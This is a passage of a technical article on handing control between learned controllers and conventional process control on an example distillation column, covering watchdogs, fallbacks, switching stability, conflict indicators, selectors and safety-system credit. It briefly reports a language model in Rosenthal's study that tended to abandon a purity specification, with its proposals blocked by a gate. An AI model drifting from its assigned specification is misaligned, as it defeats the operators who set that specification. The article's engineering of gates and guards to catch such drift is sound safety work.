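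If the outside computer stops writing to the block, the block drops to a mode that does not need the computer. Control engineers call this "mode shedding". The *EJX930A User Manual*, for a Yokogawa instrument, describes a timer that marks the remote value as bad when no update arrives in time. The owner has eight options for how the block responds, which are four rules for choosing the new mode, each with or without automatic return.

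Plants can use the same mechanism to supervise MPC. In *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a discussion among users of Emerson's DeltaV control system, one engineer explains that shedding protects a loop when outside predictive-control software loses its connection. The engineer says the timer runs out if the remote value has not changed. A learned controller may correctly send 110 °C for hours, so engineers should test whether rewriting the same number counts as an update. If it does not, a separate heartbeat has to keep the loop in remote mode.

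RCas normally sheds to Auto and ROut to Man, according to a troubleshooting table in *PID Function Block*, from an instrument manual. After a lost connection, a loop in RCas, where the learned controller supplied the setpoint, therefore keeps regulating, while a valve in ROut, which the learned controller moved directly, stays where it is until an operator moves it. On the column, the engineers would have to set the outflow valve to shed to Auto, because otherwise the PI controller they prepared as the fallback would not start. The table also notes that a timer set too short can cause shedding while the computer is working normally.

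### When holding the last value is wrong

Holding the last value avoids sudden movement and is often right for a few seconds, but it becomes wrong when process conditions change. The column's outflow valve was at 62% because extra liquid was arriving. If the inflow returns to normal while the valve stays at 62%, the level falls by 0.55 percentage points a minute. A little over an hour later, it reaches 15% and the interlock shuts off the steam.

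In *A complex DCS quandary* (Control Global, 2024), John Rezabek describes a refinery heater that burned fuel gas of widely varying heating value. During a busy start-up, the measured temperature went above the top of its configured range. The PID block classed the reading as unreliable, switched to manual and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the change of mode, and the heater nearly burned out.

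The high reading on the heater was real. The setting was sensible for a different case, in which a broken thermocouple reads falsely high and the plant may not want the controller to cut the fuel. Rezabek blames a default that treats any reading beyond the configured range as a reason to shed, even when the sensor can still measure accurately there. A second temperature sensor can often show whether the heater is hot or the first sensor has failed, which a single reading cannot do.

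Forcing every output to zero is no better as a general rule. *Communications Watchdog Timer* describes a controller that does this when its host computer stops communicating. On the column, zero would be a reasonable command for the steam valve, but sending zero to the outflow valve while the extra liquid is still arriving would raise the level from 51.5% to the operating limit in about 22 minutes.

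Most control systems allow a choice of fallback output for each loop. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* describes holding the last output or switching to a preset value when the output fails, and either action can be latched until someone resets it. A user in *Honeywell Experion PKS R430.3, Cascade Loop Initialization* lists low, high, hold and a chosen safe value as the options in Honeywell's system. A fixed value may be unsuitable for machines that share a load, because their outputs have to add up to the demand. In Caterpillar's *Failsafe Operation for Paralleled Generator Sets*, generators move smoothly to a new balance after a communication break instead of jumping to a preset output.

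The next table gives invented choices for the column, including the second reboiler that runs on waste hot water.

| What the learned controller writes | Mode | If the heartbeat stops | If the loop's main sensor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-temperature target | RCas | Auto; target ramps back to 110 °C | Steam flow ramps down to a preset rate |
| Outflow valve position | ROut | Auto; PI controller starts from the current position | Operator sets the valve, using a second level gauge |
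| Hot-water valve position | ROut | Valve ramps to 20% open | Valve ramps to 20% open |

The last column matters because the fallback often depends on the same sensor as the learned controller. If the level reading has failed, the PI level controller is no more useful than the learned one. Rosemount's PID block switches to manual when its input is bad, so the valve would again stay where it was.

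### One handover from start to finish

Suppose the learned controller's computer crashes while it is writing both the outflow valve position, at 62%, and the temperature target, at 111 °C. The DCS holds both values for 30 seconds until the watchdog times out, then moves both loops to Auto together. If it moved only one, the other might keep following a plan that no longer made sense.

The level controller has been tracking the valve, so it starts at 62%. The temperature target returns to 110 °C in two steps of half a degree, ten minutes apart. Rosemount's block has separate ramp limits for raising and lowering a setpoint. Setting either to zero removes that limit, so if an engineer entered zero to prevent movement, the setpoint would jump immediately.

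An alarm shows the cause and the new mode of each loop. Rosemount's blocks store the requested mode separately from the actual mode. The operator's screen should show both, since the requested mode can still read RCas long after the loop has shed to Auto. The DCS also confirms the transfer by checking that both loops report Auto and that the measured valve position matches the new command. If these conditions are not met within a few seconds, a second alarm prompts the operator to act. The DCS monitors the level for the next half hour, because the fallback may not control it adequately even after a smooth switch.

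### Returning control to the learned controller

Automatic return is convenient for an ordinary supervisory computer that lost its connection for a minute. In Yokogawa's scheme, "normal return" leaves the requested mode unchanged, so the computer can regain control as soon as valid data arrives. With "no return", someone has to select the remote mode again. "No return" is safer for a learned controller, which may have caused the upset or may have outdated information about the process after being offline.

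A policy often uses recent history as well as current readings. Suppose the one on the column takes the last 30 minutes of levels, temperatures and valve positions. If its memory contains only zeros after a restart, the level appears to have jumped from 0% to 50%, and its first command could be extreme. The DCS can fill the history from its own records, using the positions the valve actually held under the fallback and not those the learned controller proposed.

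Switching to a controller with internal memory takes more care. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) replaces one linear controller of a fluid flow with a simpler one, and sets the new controller's internal state from past signals so that the control signal barely changes. A neural network's internal state can rarely be calculated so directly. The practical alternative is to run the network on live data, without acting on its commands, until its memory reflects the current process.

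The learned controller's first command may still differ from the fallback's. If the valve is at 55% and the learned controller proposes 61%, the DCS can subtract 6 percentage points at the switch and gradually reduce this offset to zero over ten minutes. Rosemount's block reports the setpoint or output actually in use back to the host computer, so the learned controller can detect any difference from its own command.

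The conditions for returning control to the learned controller should be stricter than those for letting it stay in control. The guard, for example, takes over at 81% and allows a return only below 70%. This gap is called hysteresis, and alarms commonly have it too. The learned controller's ordinary permission, which ends at a level of 70%, also needs a gap so that measurement noise cannot switch the controller on and off every few seconds. Permission could return only below 60%, for instance.

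A minimum dwell time adds a second protection by keeping the fallback in charge for a set period, such as an hour, after each time it takes over. This minimum should apply only to the return to the learned controller. If the learned controller also had to stay in charge for an hour, the guard couldn't switch to the fallback when needed.

### Two stable controllers and a growing oscillation

Rapid switching can harm the process as well as the valves. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) notes that switching between two controllers can destabilise a process even if each would stabilise it alone. This can happen even when every transfer is bumpless.

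The column provides an example. Suppose the learned controller behaves near the target like a gentle PI controller with a gain of −0.2, while the fallback has its usual gain of −2. Both have an integral time of ten minutes. Let h be the distance of the level from its target. With a steady inflow, the level under either controller obeys

d²h/dt² + 0.025·|K|·dh/dt + (0.025·|K|/Ti)·h = 0,

where 0.025 is the rate at which the level changes for each point of valve opening. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The gentle controller acts like a soft spring and the fallback like a stiff one. Left in charge, the gentle controller shrinks each swing to about 70% of the one before, and the fallback to about 30%.

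Now suppose a rule switches to the fallback when the level is furthest from its 50% target, and back to the gentle controller as soon as the level returns to 50%. The fallback pulls the level back hard, so the level is moving fast when it reaches 50%. The gentle controller is slow to stop it, so the level overshoots further on the other side. Each peak is about 1.3 times the last, so an initial swing of 5 points grows to nearly 11 in under five hours.

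The return rule is flawed because it treats a level of 50% as normal even when the level is falling quickly. It should also require a small rate of change. A dwell time would help too. If the fallback kept control until the level next crossed its target, 48 minutes later, each peak would be only about 40% of the previous one. In general, the dwell time has to be long enough for the fallback to remove more of the disturbance than one round of switching can add. Engineers can estimate both amounts from simulations, but they have to search for the worst case because a learned controller's response changes with the plant's state.

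### Choosing by recent performance

Instead of switching at a fixed limit, an algorithm can compare the controllers' results. Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, runs both at once and applies a weighted average of their commands:

u = w·u_L + (1 − w)·u_C

The combined command is w·u_L + (1 − w)·u_C, where u_L is the learned command, u_C is the conventional one, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight rises when the learned controller performs better and falls when it performs worse. If the learned controller proposes 62% for the column's outflow valve and the conventional one proposes 48%, a weight of 0.25 gives 51.5%. Raising the weight steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 minutes spreads the 14-point change out at 0.7 points a minute.

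The algorithm scores both controllers over a moving period in which older results count less, and adds short-term trends so that it can react quickly. Suppose the learned controller's average error has been 0.5 and the conventional one's 1.0, and past results lose half their influence every 30 minutes. If the learned controller's error suddenly rises to 3, its score without the trends takes almost ten minutes to become worse than the conventional one's. With a half-life of five minutes, that takes less than two, but brief noise can then change the weights too.

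Bhattacharyya tested the method on a simulated fuel-cell plant that can produce either hydrogen or electricity. The usual controllers were cascaded PID loops, which can perform poorly when the plant switches between the two. The learned controller adjusted the fuel-cell stack's outlet temperature and trained while the plant ran. It eventually outperformed the PID loops, and it learned faster than reinforcement learning without a conventional controller. When conditions were unfamiliar and its performance fell, the algorithm returned control to the PID loops. The abstract gives no error figures, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

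Learning beside a working controller is an attractive way to start, because an untrained policy never controls the plant alone. But the approach needs an adequate conventional controller. *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control* (2022), an earlier version of the work, also starts from a plant that a standard controller already regulates. It is also difficult to judge the two controllers separately, because the process responds only to their combined output. Performance falls only after something has started to go wrong, so although an algorithm of this kind could choose the better controller for routine running on the column, the guard's fixed limits would still have to decide when to take over in an emergency.

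Averaging can also disrupt coordinated changes to several valves. If the learned controller cuts the feed and the steam together, different weights on the two valves would upset the balance between them, so one weight for the whole group is safer. The conventional controller also has to track the blended valve position, or its integral term will drift as it does on standby.

Some designs avoid the handover by keeping the conventional controller in service. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* adds a learned feedforward signal to the existing PID control of a nuclear plant during difficult changes in operation. If the learned part fails, the PID loop is already running. The added signal still has to fade out gradually, because removing a 14-point correction at once would move the valve 14 points, just as the stale integral term did.

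## Detecting and resolving conflicts between controllers

Running the conventional controller alongside the learned one avoids a handover, but the two can work against each other even if neither is faulty. This can happen in four ways on the example column, and each leaves a different trace in the plant's records.

### Four conflicts on one column

Suppose a configuration error leaves the PI level controller connected to the outflow valve while the learned controller also writes to it. One sends 48% and the other 62%, and the valve follows whichever command arrived last. Neither controller's commands have their usual effect on the level, and the PI controller's integral term drifts. The sign of this conflict is that the valve's position differs from a controller's last command. An operator who types in a valve position can cause the same conflict.

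Two controllers with a valve each can conflict when both valves affect the same variable. Suppose the steam loop holds the temperature at the base of a column at 110 °C. The learned controller uses the hot-water valve to control the same temperature to the same target, but its sensor reads one degree low, so it actually drives the temperature toward 111 °C. If both valves heat the base equally, and each controller moves its valve by one percentage point a minute per degree of error, the temperature settles at 110.5 °C. The hot-water valve then opens by half a point a minute while the steam valve closes at the same rate. Because the temperature stays flat, the only sign of the conflict is that the valves keep moving in opposite directions. A steam valve that started at 30% open is shut after an hour, and the column can no longer use it to correct quick disturbances.

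In *Split parallel control*, Forsman, Adlouni and Skogestad describe the same behaviour in a common conventional scheme and report that practitioners call it "fighting". In their simulation, two PI controllers with setpoints of 50 and 52 kept the variable at 51 for about 80 minutes, until one valve had closed completely. The scheme relies on one valve drifting to its limit in this way, after which the other controls the process alone.

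Sometimes the objectives are incompatible. If scale has blocked most of the outflow valve and the level is rising with the valve fully open, the column needs more steam to boil off liquid but less steam to hold the base at 110 °C. Even two well-tuned controllers can't meet both objectives with one steam valve. The sign of this conflict is that every move that reduces one error increases the other, and at least one error remains after both loops have had time to settle.

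A learned controller with wide authority can also trigger the same interlock repeatedly. Suppose it keeps the outflow and hot-water valves open far enough that the level falls by half a percentage point a minute. At 15% the interlock shuts the steam valve, less liquid boils away, and the level rises by half a percentage point a minute. If the interlock releases at 20%, the steam returns after ten minutes and the level starts to fall again. The cycle takes 20 minutes, so the interlock acts 72 times a day, and the base cools each time. A latching trip would end the cycle at the first activation.

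Anyone who reads the interlock log can easily see this conflict. Training may encourage it. If the reward penalises steam use, a policy trained on a simulator that includes the interlock may learn that steam use drops to zero whenever the interlock is active.

### Relative gain

Conflicts between different valves are the hardest to predict, because the effect of one valve can depend on whether another loop is running. In a building where several heating circuits share one supply, moving one valve changes the pressure in the other circuits, so their valves move too. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of building controls, warns that such circuits may keep adjusting to one another without settling, which engineers call hunting.

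Suppose the learned controller on the column moves the steam valve directly to control the base temperature. A PI loop controls the temperature at the top with the reflux valve, which sets how much condensed liquid runs back down the column. More steam warms both ends, and so does less reflux. Let u₁ be how far the steam valve opens and u₂ how far the reflux valve closes, both in percentage points. The eventual temperature changes, in tenths of a degree, are

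base: y₁ = 2u₁ + 1.5u₂

top: y₂ = 1.5u₁ + 2u₂

If the reflux loop is in manual, u₂ is zero and each point of steam raises y₁ by 2. If the reflux loop instead holds the top temperature perfectly, y₂ stays at zero, which requires u₂ = −0.75u₁. The base then responds by

y₁ = 2u₁ − 1.125u₁ = 0.875u₁.

The relative gain is the first response divided by the second:

λ = 1/(1 − k₁₂k₂₁/(k₁₁k₂₂)) = 1/(1 − 2.25/4) ≈ 2.29,

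where the k's are the four gains. A relative gain of 1 would mean that the other loop makes no difference. de Prada points out in lecture slides that the four gains alone are a poor measure of interaction, because they depend on the units and do not show how a loop's gain changes when another loop switches between automatic and manual.

That change can destabilise a learned controller. Suppose engineers train the policy with the reflux loop in automatic. It learns to raise the base temperature by 1 °C by opening the steam valve 10/0.875, or about 11.4 points. If an operator later puts the reflux loop in manual, the same move raises the temperature by 2.3 °C, an overshoot of 1.3 °C. The policy's correction then overshoots by 1.7 °C in the other direction, and each error is about 1.29 times as large as the last.

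Training in manual and running in automatic is less dangerous. When the policy opens the steam valve by 5 points, the temperature rises by only 0.44 °C instead of 1 °C, so the policy needs four moves to remove 90% of the error. The temperature approaches its target slowly but doesn't oscillate.

When the other loop goes to manual, a policy that tries to correct the whole error in one move generally multiplies the error by 1 − λ with each move, so the oscillation grows if λ is above 2. A policy that corrects only half the error each time would remain stable on this column. Operators also tend to change modes when the plant is already hard to control. According to AIChE, plants sometimes put loops in manual to get through large disturbances or calm an unstable response, a common practice in ethylene plants during cracking-heater swaps and dryer switches.

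Column A, the simulated column in Rosenthal's study, has a relative gain of about 36. Closing the second composition loop reduces a valve's effect to less than 3% of what it is with that loop open. A policy trained with the loop in automatic would have to correct less than 6% of the error at each move to stay stable with the loop in manual. The model would also have to be very accurate, because a 3% error in one of the four gains could reverse the predicted direction of the response. Grosdidier (1986) derived rigorous links between the relative gain, stability and sensitivity to such model errors.

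For comparison, *A Simple Discretization Scheme for Gain Matrix Conditioning* (2022), which uses a refinery debutanizer column as its example, flags a pair of valves and variables as troublesome when its relative gain exceeds 12. Rosenthal's language model did not have to handle this coupling at the valves because the MPC calculated both valve moves together. A learned controller that moved one of Column A's valves while a separate PI loop moved the other would have to handle all of it.

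Engineers can give the policy the mode of each neighbouring loop as an input and train it with those loops in both modes, or have the DCS withdraw the policy's permission when a coupled loop changes mode. They can also extend a commissioning test that Vyas and Mercangöz applied to all eight loops of their simulated plant. Each loop had to move in the right direction at first, settle without setting off an interlock or a top-priority alarm, and return to its starting point. Engineers should repeat the test with the neighbouring loops in manual and in automatic.

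### Indicators for a running plant

The table gives six indicators of conflict, with invented thresholds for the column. The delays apply when the learned controller sends a command every ten minutes.

| Indicator | Rule | Common false alarm | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve ownership | A write comes from anyone but the valve's recorded owner | Late message from the previous owner after a handover | 1 second |
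| Command and position | They differ by more than 3 points for 30 seconds | Slow valve or badly calibrated position sensor | 30 seconds |
| Altered commands | The DCS clamps or blocks 3 of the last 6 commands | Target that sits on a limit | At least 20 minutes |
| Opposing moves | The index O stays above 0.8 for 30 minutes | Deliberate exchange of steam for waste heat | 30 minutes |
| Oscillation | Six large half-cycles in a row | Sticking valve or a cycle from upstream | 24 minutes for an eight-minute cycle |
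| Prediction error | The error exceeds three standard deviations on two moves in a row | Unmeasured disturbance or outdated model | 20 minutes |

The simplest of these methods is to record one owner for each valve and setpoint and update the record at every handover. This also prevents conflicts, because the DCS can reject writes from any controller that isn't the owner. The record has to match what is actually driving the valve. AIChE notes that a controller can remain in automatic mode while it is only tracking, because a block downstream of it is in the wrong mode. The DCS should therefore check each controller's status as well as its mode.

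Comparing the command with the valve's position reveals conflicts that the ownership record doesn't show, such as an interlock that has taken over the valve. It also reveals sticking valves, which need maintenance even though they aren't a conflict between controllers.

Counts of altered commands are easy to misread. In the runs where Rosenthal's language model tended to abandon the purity specification, the gate blocked 23 of 120 proposals. At the normal operating point, after a rise in feed composition, it blocked 110 of 120, yet the control error was the same with and without the gate. A simple count therefore makes the harmless case look almost five times worse than the dangerous one. All 110 blocks replaced the specification with itself, so counting only blocks that change the command would exclude them.

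The operator needs to know which proposals the gate rejected, as well as how many. In one of Rosenthal's runs, the model eventually proposed returning to the original purity targets. The gate rejected this because its simulation predicted a negative flow, which is physically impossible. A count of rejections would not show that the targets were right but the column could not reach them in one step.

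For opposing moves, let a and b be the effects of the two controllers' moves on the shared variable during each interval. An index of how much they cancel is

O = 1 − Σ|a + b| / Σ(|a| + |b|).

The index is 0 if the moves always reinforce each other and 1 if they cancel completely, as the steam and hot-water valve moves did at 110.5 °C. It means little when the valves have hardly moved, so the DCS should ignore it below some minimum total movement.

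The index is high for coupled loops even when they are working normally. In the relative-gain example, one point of steam changes y₁ by 2, and the reflux loop's response cancels 1.125 of that, which gives an index of 0.72. On Column A, where the relative gain is 36, the index would be about 0.99 and would indicate a constant conflict. Engineers should therefore set the threshold from records of normal operation, and also require that one of the valves is approaching its limit.

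Some opposition between controllers can be useful. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, simulates a vessel that separates gas from liquid. One controller uses a compressor to hold the pressure at 70 bar, and another uses the feed valve to hold it at 71 bar. When the feed valve's setpoint rose from 47% to 55%, the controllers opposed each other for a while and the pressure stayed near 70.5 bar. With the feed valve's pressure controller switched off, the feed rose faster and the pressure peaked at almost 73 bar.

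A simple oscillation detector measures the area between the variable and its target from one crossing of the target to the next. For a regular swing of amplitude A and period P, that area is AP/π. The limit would be about 1.3 degree-minutes to catch swings of half a degree or more with an eight-minute period. Requiring six large half-cycles screens out single disturbances but delays detection in slow loops. If each half-cycle of the column's level lasts 48 minutes, detection takes almost five hours.

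The detector also does not identify the cause of an oscillation. Freezing the learned controller's output for a few cycles is a useful test, but if the oscillation stops, the learned controller is not necessarily the cause, because freezing either of two coupled controllers may stop it.

Engineers can prevent some of these oscillations by limiting how hard each controller acts. If two controllers with equal effects push in the same direction, the total gain doubles. Forsman and colleagues therefore recommend a gain margin of at least 2, meaning each loop would remain stable if its gain doubled. In their simulations with a margin of 1.31, an initial oscillation died out when the setpoints were 2 units apart but continued indefinitely when they were 1 unit apart. Because a neural network has no single gain to look up, engineers can instead test it in the simulator by doubling every move it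 makes and checking whether the process stays stable.

Prediction error is the most informative indicator for a learned controller because it shows whether a valve still has the effect that the policy's training assumed. Suppose a model of the column predicts that a steam move will raise the base temperature by 1 °C, but it rises by only 0.44 °C. If the prediction error normally has a standard deviation of 0.15 °C, the miss of 0.56 °C exceeds the threshold of 0.45 °C. The shortfall also matches the reduction expected when the reflux loop goes from manual to automatic, so that loop's mode is the first thing to check. But a change in the feed can produce the same shortfall, and a disturbance that lasts half an hour will make two predictions in a row inaccurate.

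### Finding conflicts before start-up

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such conflicts before the plant runs. Older hazard studies often start from a component failure, while STPA also covers accidents caused by "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed", according to its handbook, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025).

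The analysis has four steps. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as a level so low that the column's reboiler boils dry. They then draw the control structure, with an arrow for every command and measurement. On the column, the temperature loop and the interlock both have arrows to the steam valve, so the diagram needs a rule for which takes priority. If two commands affect the same variable through different valves, that is a reason to calculate the relative gain.

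In the third step, analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), which applies the method to a neural-network controller with a guard, lists four ways: the controller gives the command in the wrong context, fails to give it when needed, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. For the learned controller's command to open the hot-water valve, the entries might be:

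- It opens the valve while the outflow valve is above 50%, so the level falls twice as fast.
- It does not open the valve when waste heat must replace lost steam, so the base cools.
- It opens the valve before the steam loop is back in automatic, so the base overheats.
- It keeps the valve open after the level has fallen below 30%.

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains that a controller may contain a model of the process it controls, and that this model may be wrong. The relative-gain problem fits this description well, because a policy trained with the reflux loop in automatic responds as if the loop were always in that mode, even after an operator changes it. The DCS must therefore send the loop's mode to the policy or withdraw the policy's permission.

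STPA depends on analysts thinking of the right contexts, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Six controllers with two commands each produce 48 entries in the third step and 60 pairs of commands from different controllers. Any of those pairs could be harmful even if each command is safe alone. The diagram shortens the work because analysts can start with pairs that share a valve or a variable. STPA also does not estimate how often a conflict will occur, so the indicators are still needed.

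The 2022 study includes an optional final step in which engineers decide which requirements they can realistically implement. This step is worth keeping for a learned controller because some requirements are much easier to verify than others. A technician can test in a minute whether the DCS withdraws its permission when the reflux loop goes to manual, but nobody can verify that a policy will recognise every unusual state.

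### Fixed priority through selectors

Once engineers know which objectives can conflict, they can decide in advance which one takes priority. Conventional control does this with selectors, simple blocks that pass on the highest or lowest of several commands. Each limit has its own controller, and the selectors determine which controller moves the valve.

Skogestad gives two rules for arranging selectors. A limit needs a high selector if opening the valve further helps to satisfy it, and a low selector if closing the valve further does. If limits of both kinds can conflict, the selector for the more important limit goes last, next to the valve.

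On the column, more steam helps to keep the level below its limit, while less steam helps to keep the pressure below its limit. If pressure is more important, the steam valve receives

u = min(u_P, max(u_L, u_A)),

where u_A is the learned controller's command, u_L comes from the level-limit controller and u_P from the pressure-limit controller. In normal running u_L might be 10% and u_P 70%, so the learned controller can use anything in between. Now suppose the outflow valve is blocked and the level-limit controller asks for 45%, but the pressure-limit controller allows only 40%. The valve goes to 40% whether the learned controller asks for 0%, 30% or 100%. The level keeps rising, though more slowly, and the operator can see that the pressure limit has overruled the level limit.

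This simple logic gives a strong guarantee without requiring anyone to understand the learned controller, but the guarantee depends on well-designed limit controllers. *When are selector control strategies optimal for constrained monotone systems?* (2023) recommends that they respond fast with little overshoot, and warns that their integral terms can wind up when the loops switch. The tracking used for bumpless transfer solves that problem. Industry also uses selectors on fast equipment. In *Model based MIN/MAX override control of centrifugal compressor systems* (2023), a main controller runs the compressor, and separate limit controllers override it to prevent surge (a violent reversal of flow) or excessive discharge pressure.

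Skogestad acknowledges that selectors can chatter when measurements are noisy, although good tracking usually prevents this, and more than 60 years of industrial experience support the method. More seriously, a selector can make two limits appear incompatible when a second valve could satisfy both. On the column, the selector on the steam valve lets the level rise because it cannot cut the feed. Another level controller could cut the feed when the level reaches 78%. MPC may be simpler when there are many valves and limits, as Skogestad also says.

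Selectors do not help when two controllers use different valves for the same variable and no limit is involved. In that case, it is better to give the valves different jobs, such as having the steam valve make quick corrections while the waste-heat valve carries the steady load. Engineers call this mid-ranging, and Hägglund (2020) proposes an improved version for the common case of two valves and one variable. If an interlock activates twice in an hour, the DCS can withdraw the learned controller's permission and leave the operator to restore it.

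### Language-model agents in a cow barn

Skogestad demonstrates selectors on a simulated barn with 80 cows, one fan and one heater. More ventilation removes carbon dioxide but cools the barn, so the objectives conflict in cold weather. Keeping carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million (ppm) has the lowest priority, keeping the temperature above 0 °C comes next, and keeping carbon dioxide below 3,000 ppm, the level at which the cows would become sick, has the highest.

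When it is −20 °C outside, the heater is at full power and the controller for the 1,000 ppm carbon dioxide limit would speed up the fan. The controller for the 0 °C limit has a higher priority and slows the fan to 24%, so the barn stays at 0 °C with about 1,500 ppm. At −40 °C, slowing the fan enough to keep the barn at 0 °C would push the carbon dioxide above 3,000 ppm, so the last selector keeps the fan at about 10% and the temperature falls to −6.4 °C. Ordinary PI controllers do all of this. Adding a one-minute delay to each measurement hardly changed the results, and a three-minute delay caused only minor oscillation.

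Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, put language models into a similar structure. Each feedback loop has its own agent, whose instructions cover only that loop's variable, setpoint, priority and type of selector. An orchestrator combines the agents' commands. Nogueira and Skogestad tried two versions, a fixed chain of selector rules and a slower one based on Anthropic's Claude model. With the fixed rules, the priority order settles every conflict between limits in the same way, whatever the agents write.

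The test simulated a dairy barn over four days of mixed seasonal weather. The agents used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on a single consumer graphics card with no internet connection. They acted every five minutes and gave a written reason for each decision, which operators could keep as a logbook. The abstract describes the decisions as auditable but gives no figures for control error and no comparison with PI controllers. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the arrangement can run and leave a readable record than that it controlled the barn well. Rosenthal, whose gate simulates each proposal instead of ranking it, also notes that the evidence comes from a single ventilation case.

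*The CASE Framework* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents in companies, objects that research applying control theory to language-model agents does not explain what happens when the agents interact. This objection is too harsh about limits, because the selectors specify exactly which agent takes priority, but it is fair about oscillation and coupling, because a fixed priority order does not ensure that the agents' moves settle. Timing adds to this concern because, in Skogestad's barn model, carbon dioxide and temperature respond with time constants of about six minutes, so an agent that acts every five minutes makes only about one decision per time constant.

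A selector also cannot correct a bad command from the agent responsible for a limit. If carbon dioxide reaches 3,500 ppm and its agent mistakenly requests a fan speed of 5%, a high selector may pass on 10% from another agent, and the gas keeps accumulating even though the priority rule has worked as designed. A safer arrangement would keep a PI controller on every important limit and let the language model supply only the desired fan speed, which the selectors can overrule. That speed would go into the first selector, the one furthest from the fan, as Skogestad recommends for desired values in his third rule.

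## Whether independent safety systems cover a learned controller's errors

Selectors, gates and PI limit controllers all belong to normal control. If they fail together with the learned controller, the last automatic protection on the example column is the trip that shuts off the feed at 90%. Advocates of direct control cite this kind of protection. ENEOS Materials kept its alarms, interlocks and safety systems in service at Yokkaichi during its four trouble-free years. The argument holds if the trip shares nothing important with the controller, seldom has to act, and faces only the upsets its designers planned for. A learned controller can undermine all three conditions without writing to the safety system.

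### How much protection normal control may count for

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. Engineers who apply it usually do a layer of protection analysis, in which they estimate how often something could start a dangerous sequence, list the protection layers that could stop it, and give each layer a risk reduction factor. A layer with a factor of 10 fails on one in every ten demands, meaning occasions when it has to act.

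In a podcast, Ed Marszal explains that the standard does not let analysts assume that dangerous failures of normal control start an accident sequence less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour. That is 0.088 times a year, which most companies round to 0.1, or once in ten years. Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the US committee for these systems since 1994, thinks the figure is pessimistic for ordinary loops, since a small plant with 100 loops would then have ten such failures a year. But the figure also has to cover human error, because operators put loops in manual and engineers alter them without formal review. An owner who wants to claim a lower rate has to design and maintain the loop to the safety standard.

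A rate of 0.1 dangerous errors a year may be optimistic for a learned controller. If a controller has run for T years without a dangerous error, the highest rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/T a year. A controller would need to run for 30 years without a dangerous error to support a rate of 0.1, and the four years at Yokkaichi support only 0.75. Ten controllers would accumulate 30 years of operation in three years, but their records could be combined only if the controllers and their columns were nearly identical.

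The standard also limits how much risk reduction can be credited to the normal control system as a protection layer. According to Kenexis, the risk reduction factor may not exceed 10, and at most two items in any sequence of events may depend on the normal control system. These can be the failure that starts the sequence and one protection layer, or two protection layers if something else starts it. Marszal's rule of thumb is that the two items may share a processor but need separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves.

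A small calculation shows the reason for the limit of two. Suppose each layer fails independently in 9% of demands, and the processor they share fails in 0.1%. Two layers then fail together in about 0.9% of demands, slightly better than the one in 100 that analysts would claim. Three layers fail together in 0.17%, or about one demand in 580, which is much worse than the one in 1,000 that three factors of 10 would suggest.

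Suppose the column's level loop fails and shuts the outflow valve once in ten years. The 80% alarm gives the operator ten minutes to act before the trip, so if the alarm has its own level sensor, the analyst may credit it with cutting the overfill rate by a factor of 10. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, the column overfills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year. Now suppose a learned controller replaces the loop, and a gate in the DCS checks its commands. The controller, the gate and the alarm are all part of the normal control system, so the analyst may count the gate or the alarm but not both; counting both would overstate the protection tenfold.

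The cautious course is to count a learned controller as part of normal control, because it performs that function even when it runs on its own computer. An owner could argue that running it separately means its errors are not failures of the DCS, so both layers can be counted.

### Five times as many demands

The alarm depends on a person, so this estimate counts only the trip. If the trip fails once in 100 demands and gets 0.1 demands a year, the column overfills 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller runs closer to the limit and raises demands to 0.5 a year, the column overfills five times as often, or once in 200 years, even though the trip is just as reliable. To return to once in 1,000 years, the trip could fail only once in 500 demands, which might take a second sensor and a second shut-off valve.

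A learned controller can cause this increase without acting recklessly. Suppose blockages downstream stop the column's outflow about seven times a year, for 9.3 minutes on average, and the chance that a blockage outlasts t minutes is e^(−t/9.3). Then 1.4% of blockages last the 40 minutes that the level needs to rise from 50% to 90%, which gives roughly 0.1 demands a year if nobody intervenes. If the controller holds the level at 65% to keep a reserve of liquid, the rise takes only 25 minutes. Nearly 7% of blockages last that long, so demands rise to about 0.5 a year. A level of 65% is inside the controller's permitted range, and no single command looks wrong. The increase could also go unnoticed at first, because at 0.5 demands a year there is a 61% chance of having none in the first year.

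A learned system can also place extra demands on a safety system without controlling anything. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC), gives a hypothetical example. An AI system analyses maintenance data from a power station's turbine and identifies maintenance that the operator could drop. With less maintenance, the turbine trips more often without good reason. This causes reactor trips, so the reactor's protection has to act more often than it should.

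A learned controller can also make overfilling less likely. If it cuts the feed when the outflow stops, which the level loop cannot do, demands on the trip might fall to 0.02 a year and overfilling to once in 5,000 years. The owner can't claim this gain in the analysis, because assumed failure rates can't go below a set minimum. That limit seems right for a new controller, since an owner could otherwise use the unproven gain to justify a weaker trip.

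### When demands exceed one a year

Multiplying the number of demands on a safety function by its chance of failure works only when demands are rare. The first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), measures a safety function's performance by either its average probability of failure on demand or its frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers switch to the hourly measure once demands exceed one a year.

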